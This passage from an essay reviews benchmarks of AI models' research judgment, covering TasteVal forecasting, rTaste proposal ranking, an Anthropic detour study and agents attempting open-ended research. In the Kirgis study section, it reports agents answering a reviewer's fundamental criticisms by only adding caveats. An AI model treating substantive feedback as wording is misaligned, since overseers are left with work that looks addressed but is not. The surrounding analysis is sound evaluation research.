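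Wang and colleagues also ran a longer test on one project, with eight rounds of 16 new changes and three choices each. Over five trials, records from the same project raised the best gain found by an average of 15.8%, and records from other projects raised it by an average of 11.6%.

In that test, as in the others, they measured every gain from the same unchanged starting system. A change that helps in round two isn't added to the system for round three. This resembles the earlier model of drawing ideas from a pool, except that new ideas keep arriving. A change is worth the same in round eight as in round one, so the model judging it doesn't have to account for how far the research has come. In most real projects, later changes build on earlier ones, and a second improvement of the same kind may add little.

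One example involves something like depletion. Variants of an optimizer called Muon had mostly helped in other projects, so the simple method predicted that another variant would help in a project called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the new variant made its result worse by 0.036 bits per byte. Claude, without any records, had predicted that the result would worsen by 0.035. Recognising that a project has already made an easy gain is part of knowing its position on the curve, but Wang and colleagues did not test this skill separately.

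### Predicting the next score in a run

The forecasting test in TasteVal comes closer to measuring whether a model can place a research direction on its progress curve. Jaffe and Sherburn used 1,173 experiments from 120 runs by models and people. For each experiment, a model read the task, the proposed experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the run, then predicted the new score. The model can therefore see whether progress has been slowing, which a pairwise judge usually can't because it sees two ideas and no scores.

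Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in the same run. If $y_n$ is the score of experiment $n$ and $\hat{y}_n$ is the prediction, the scaled error is

$$e_n = \min\left(2,\ \frac{|\hat{y}_n - y_n|}{\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{j=2}^{n-1}|y_j - y_{j-1}|}\right)$$

Suppose a run scores 40, 50, 54 and 56, and then 57. The average change across the first four scores is 5.3 points, and the error is the distance between the prediction and 57, divided by that average. A model that adds the average gain to the last score predicts 61.3 and has an error of 0.81. A model that accounts for the slowdown and predicts 56 has an error of 0.19.

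| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Best models | about 0.41 |
| Estimated minimum, given random variation | 0.211 |

The figure for the best models follows from Jaffe and Sherburn's statement that models have closed half the gap between the first row and the last. They estimated the minimum by running 24 experiments nine times each. The S-curve they fitted to the models' errors by release date suggests that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, assuming that progress in forecasting follows a logistic curve.

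Repeating the best score so far is the more useful comparison because it amounts to predicting that the run has reached a plateau. The models clearly beat it, but they could do so without predicting any new records, because many experiments score below the best so far and a model that identifies them will reduce its error. The average also combines early and late experiments. To test whether models can detect when a run is nearly finished, researchers could use the same data but score only late experiments, asking whether each would set a record.

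The test may also contain too few small adjustments, the most common kind of late experiment, which agents often make when they are running out of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn removed descriptions that referred to earlier experiments. This left only self-contained descriptions, but it probably also removed many of these adjustments.

### Measuring efficiency when curves are flat

TasteVal's main result is that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts. This measures how well a model does research, not whether it can predict when progress will stop. Flat curves also strongly affect the result because Jaffe and Sherburn compare two runs at the lower of their final scores. They count the weaker run's whole 40-hour budget, but only the time the stronger run took to reach that score.

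Suppose a model and an expert both reach 70 points after 15 hours and then plateau. If the model later reaches 70.1, its multiplier is 40/15, or about 2.7. If the expert makes that gain instead, the model's multiplier is 15/40, or about 0.4. The multiplier therefore changes sevenfold depending on which of them gains 0.1 points. Averaging over six runs on each of eight tasks reduces this problem, but Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers for single tasks often differ by factors of ten or more.

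Flat curves may also help explain why two trends in TasteVal differ so much. The efficiency of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert have doubled only every 14.6 months. Near the top of a curve, a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in computing power.

The transcripts contain more direct evidence about stopping. The strongest human contestants measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which makes it harder to tell slow progress from noise. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for cancelling an experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient,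 but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have improved.

### Agents ranking their own proposals

In rTaste, Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Each model, working alone or as a team of copies, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 proposals. Three models, including two of the six that made the proposals, rated the results.

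The experiment that the agents ranked highest was the one the raters valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. That was only 3 percentage points better than always picking the experiment the agent had written down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The data don't show that the rankings have a useful advantage over this rule, but they don't rule one out.

The agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and rank them highest. About 61% of the experiments written first appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had made separately, compared with 35% of those written fifth. Top-ranked experiments also passed the agent's threshold more often than bottom-ranked ones (47% against 29%). An agent that ranks this way may choose safe experiments with clear results over uncertain ones that could open up a new direction.

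Kanke tested the agents' probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the average success rate. A fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals did about as well, so the agents' own reading and literature searches had not measurably improved their forecasts.

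This test covers only the first steps after a new paper, so it doesn't show whether models can recognise a direction in decline. Models also produced all the labels, and the raters saw the results before judging an experiment's value.

### Detours and dead ends

Anthropic picked 129 Claude Code sessions from between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual step was better.

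Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could move either figure by about eight points, so the size of the rise is uncertain, though the rise is probably real.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had gone badly, so the figures don't show that Claude chose better than researchers in general. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the time when the researcher's choice had gone badly and 20% of the time when it had been strong would beat the researcher half the time overall only if about 68% of all choices went badly.

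The second set of moments shows that the judge doesn't always prefer a suggestion from Claude. A deeper problem remains, because the judge knew where the researcher's step had led, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. A plausible suggestion that would also have failed can easily look better than a step known to have failed.

This study tests whether a model can avoid a poor path after seeing the work so far. But the detours happened within single sessions, such as an investigation of why a training run kept crashing. The models also had to choose before the detour began, so the study didn't test whether they would notice a dead end after entering it.

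In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The people who wrote those two papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents had reasonable ideas at the start, some of which the authors recognised as similar to their own early approaches. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether they would work. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

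They therefore left promising directions too early and stayed with weak ones too long. Leaving too early is especially harmful on an S-curve, because a good direction can look poor during its slow start. Staying too long is similar to what Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did when it wrote that it should change direction and then proposed another variation.

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper also warned the agents. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. A judge's advice is of little use if the agent treats a fundamental problem as a matter of wording. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer might reject everything, since neither paper was good enough to test whether it could recognise good work.

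This evidence is limited because it covers only two research questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced nearly all the same failures.

### Later dates and later stages

A model trained to judge research directions should be tested on work that is newer than its training data and from a later stage of the S-curve. Several studies test on newer work to some extent, but none tests mature directions separately.

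| Study | Record available to the model | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Summaries of related papers | Ideas from after June 2024 |
| *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* | None | Same years as training; a second test uses papers from 2024 on |
| Foster and colleagues | Earlier programs and scores | New tasks with different kinds of data |
| Wang and colleagues | Past changes and their gains | New changes, some in unfamiliar projects |
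| Jaffe and Sherburn | All earlier scores in the run | Experiments on unpublished tasks |
| Kanke | One recent paper and its code | Experiments that the agents proposed |
| Anthropic | The session before the detour | Real sessions from early 2026 |

A paper from 2025 may open a new direction or add a small gain to an old one, so its date doesn't show what stage the direction has reached. Wen and colleagues' 77% accuracy combines both kinds of paper. Researchers could distinguish them by dating the start of each family of methods, counting earlier attempts, and reporting accuracy separately for young and old families.

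TasteVal's records could support a more direct test, in which researchers show a judge the first 30 hours of each 40-hour run and ask whether the last ten will bring any improvement. The answer would depend heavily on which model did the research. After 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen result, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. A judge that learned from GPT-5's runs to always predict no improvement would be right 79% of the time on those runs, but 57% on Fable 5.1's.
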